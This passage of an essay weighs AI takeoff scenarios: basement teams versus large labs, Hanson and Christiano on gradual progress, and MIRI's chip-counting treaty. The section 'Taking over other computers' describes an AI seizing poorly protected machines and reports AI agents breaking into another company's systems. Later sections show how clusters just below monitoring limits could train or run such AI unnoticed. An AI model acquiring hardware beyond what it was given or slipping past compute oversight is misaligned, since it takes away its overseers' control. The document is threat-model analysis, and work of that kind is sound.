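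A basement team could not afford this, but the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra would be enough for about fifty such runs. OpenAI could then use the clumsy AI for AI research while the method was still far too inefficient for a gaming card. The commenter expected AI on a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one card.

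In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander also expects large companies to take over any promising new method. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger systems. The data centres now exist, so a company that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain.

Alexander also estimates how soon such a method might appear, using the rule of thumb that the longer people have waited for something, the longer they should expect to keep waiting. If the last big advance came t years ago, the chance of waiting at least x more years is t ÷ (t + x). The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of no equally important advance in the next three years was 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of one. This estimate is only a rough starting point, because the rule uses no information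 about AI research itself.

Large data centres make it harder for a small team to win, but they could make takeoff more sudden. The hardware overhang would let a company that adopted the new method start with millions of copies of the AI.

Byrnes doubts that companies would notice the method in time. He expects it to look like a minor research topic until it was almost complete, because until then it would do nothing that language models didn't already do better. The commenter replied that developers could get something useful sooner by combining an early version with language models. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. For example, a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and he thinks they would learn less if they had a habit of repeating such remarks.

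Another commenter argued that partial copies of the human brain's algorithm should be useful, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps the animal that has it, so each step towards the human brain must have been useful. A third commenter objected that a steam engine copied part by part may not run until it has its last part. Abilities that help an animal also may not be useful to customers. An AI with the abilities of a rat might contain most of the important ideas, but few companies would pay to use it.

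Games provide some evidence for sudden gains. The first commenter estimated that a version of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to above the best within 25 hours of training. This took less than three times as much computation as it had used up to then. But Go programs as a whole took many years to cross the human range. The commenter thought that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would normally take 30 to 300 times more computation.

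For AI in general, the same commenter expected each tenfold increase in computation, or an equal gain in efficiency, to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability near the level of top experts. A hundredfold increase would add 2.4, slightly more than the difference between an average professional and one at the 99th percentile. A basement team might manage one such increase by renting chips, but it would need several to get far ahead of everyone else.

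The commenter put the chance of a basement takeoff at about 3%, meaning that a team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. The commenter gave about 10% to a sudden jump, before AI could do all AI research, worth at least two years of normal progress. Both figures are personal guesses, but they separate two possibilities that people often combine, since progress could jump without a small team being the one to benefit.

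### Hanson and Christiano on gradual progress

In the 2008 debate, Hanson argued that one team was very unlikely to outgrow the whole world, because progress depends on improvements that spread through an economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group invented the computer mouse in the 1960s and planned to use each new tool to build better ones. Engelbart had excellent ideas, but the group never took over even the computer industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. A team that keeps its work secret has a harder time benefiting from that community.

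Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of a valuable technology is usually easier to build and almost as profitable, so if many people are trying, somebody will build it first. AI a little below human level should therefore change the economy before human-level AI arrives. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, before the fastest part of takeoff.

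Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception. Christiano thought they were a special case because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that worse versions often exist without being worth much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining in Chicago in 1942, it was almost finished but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but customers could not use them as slower aeroplanes.

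Byrnes gives other examples of simple inventions that came surprisingly late, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. They show that people can overlook good ideas for years. But no industry was spending billions of dollars to find them, so they are weak evidence that AI companies would overlook something as valuable as human-level AI.

### What happened from 2012 to 2026

AlexNet fits part of the basement scenario. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. In the main image-recognition contest of 2012, it got about 15% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. But the researchers published their method, Google bought their company a few months later, and within two years nearly all the leading entries in the contest used similar networks.

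The transformer also began on fairly modest hardware. In 2017 its inventors at Google trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. They published the design, and OpenAI used it for GPT-1 the following year. Companies now keep more of their methods secret, yet competitors still catch up quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model for anyone to download in January 2025.

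So Byrnes has good reason to think that a small team could discover the next important method. But AlexNet's approach and the transformer became far more powerful when companies applied more computing power to them, and neither gave its inventors a lasting lead. This fits Hanson's view that improvements spread.

Events so far have also fit Christiano's view. AI that falls short of a capable human in many ways already supports companies that spend billions of dollars on computing every quarter. In the comments on Byrnes's post, the sceptic who put the basement takeoff at 3% judged that this level of investment was about twice as likely if takeoff was going to be gradual than if it was going to be sudden. If so, someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give a sudden takeoff a one-in-three chance. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, though, so Christiano's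 boldest prediction remains untested.

Byrnes can accept all of this, because the events since 2012 all concern deep learning, and he thinks language models can attract enormous investment and still be the wrong route to human-level AI. But his own account makes a secret discovery less likely, because he expects progress towards the new method to come mainly from researchers who test small models and publish their papers and code. Other groups would then have most of the same ideas and code. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups or individuals could train the finished AI, so its inventors might have competitors within months.

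### Taking over other computers

A small project could grow much faster if its AI obtained more hardware. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes to itself. In his scenario, the AI then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet. He called this a "resource bonanza", and noted that there might also be legal ways to get a lot of computing power quickly.

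With 5,000 times as much hardware, the fifty years of work would take less than four days if it divided perfectly among the machines. If speed grew only with the square root of computing power, the work would take about eight and a half months. The second figure may be more realistic for research, where many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. So AI does not have to be superhuman in every field to get into computers its developers never gave it access to. But access to a few systems is much less than control of thousands of computers for long enough to do useful research with them.

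Scattered computers are more useful to a small AI than to a large one. A 10 GB program fits on one gaming card, so each extra card can run a separate copy. Kimi K2.6, at 500 GB, would need at least sixteen cards with 32 GB each. If those cards were in different homes and each transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take 0.8 seconds per token. In a data centre, the same model can generate 35 tokens a second for each user.

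The owners of a small program could rent computers, so the program might not need to take any over. An H100 rented at $2.50 an hour could run seven copies at 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, or about 36 cents an hour for each. If each copy earned $20 an hour, its profit could cover the rent for more than fifty others. The project would soon need many customers and more chips than were available to rent. This is the dependence on other people that Hanson had in mind, and it would make the project hard to hide.

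### Rules based on counting chips

Many proposals for controlling AI rely on the large numbers of specialised chips that training now takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. Under the treaty, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

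The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. This would seriously hinder anyone training a large language model in secret.

It would be a much smaller obstacle for Byrnes's brain-like AI. His training estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is above the lower limit, so the developers would legally need approval. But a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could finish training in about two weeks, and inspectors would have no routine way to notice.

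The same cluster could also run copies of a finished program. The next table shows how many it could run at peak speed, given the limits of the chips' arithmetic and their 1,280 GB of memory.

| What one copy needs | Copies on 16 H100s at human speed |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s (Metaculus) | None; one copy would run at about a twentieth of human speed |
| 10^15 FLOP/s and 100 GB (Carlsmith) | 12 |
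| 10^14 FLOP/s and 10 GB (Byrnes) | 128 |
| 10^10 FLOP/s and 0.5 GB (reference desktop) | 2,560 |

Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to stop dangerous AI before anybody trains it, and they say controls on running finished models would have to be more invasive. They also recognise that better methods would weaken limits on chips. They assume the computation needed to train a given AI falls threefold a year, so the largest safe cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. After four or five years it would be no more powerful than one gaming card, and after thirteen it would match the reference desktop. A single invention could speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

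Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make AI more capable. They think this restriction is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But they concede that the treaty would not be robust if a method other than deep learning succeeded with much less computation. A ban that covered only machine learning might even encourage researchers to look for such a method.

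Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that governments could stop people from testing small models and publishing the results. He points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and a court later found the restrictions unconstitutional. Governments could still delay the discovery by making the research harder to fund or publish, but they would have to watch people and ideas as well as data centres.

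If researchers did find a small enough program, the limits would have to cover ordinary computers. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests restricting desktops to well below the power of a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer that does about 1.35 × 10^10 FLOP/s, slightly more than the reference desktop. Because people can connect many weak computers, it recommends setting any limit at least a thousand times below the level that seems dangerous. If a single 2003 desktop were enough for human-level AI, that margin would put the limit at 10^7 FLOP/s, a twentieth of the speed of a 1996 home PC. Governments would then have to remove or restrict nearly every phone and computer in use.
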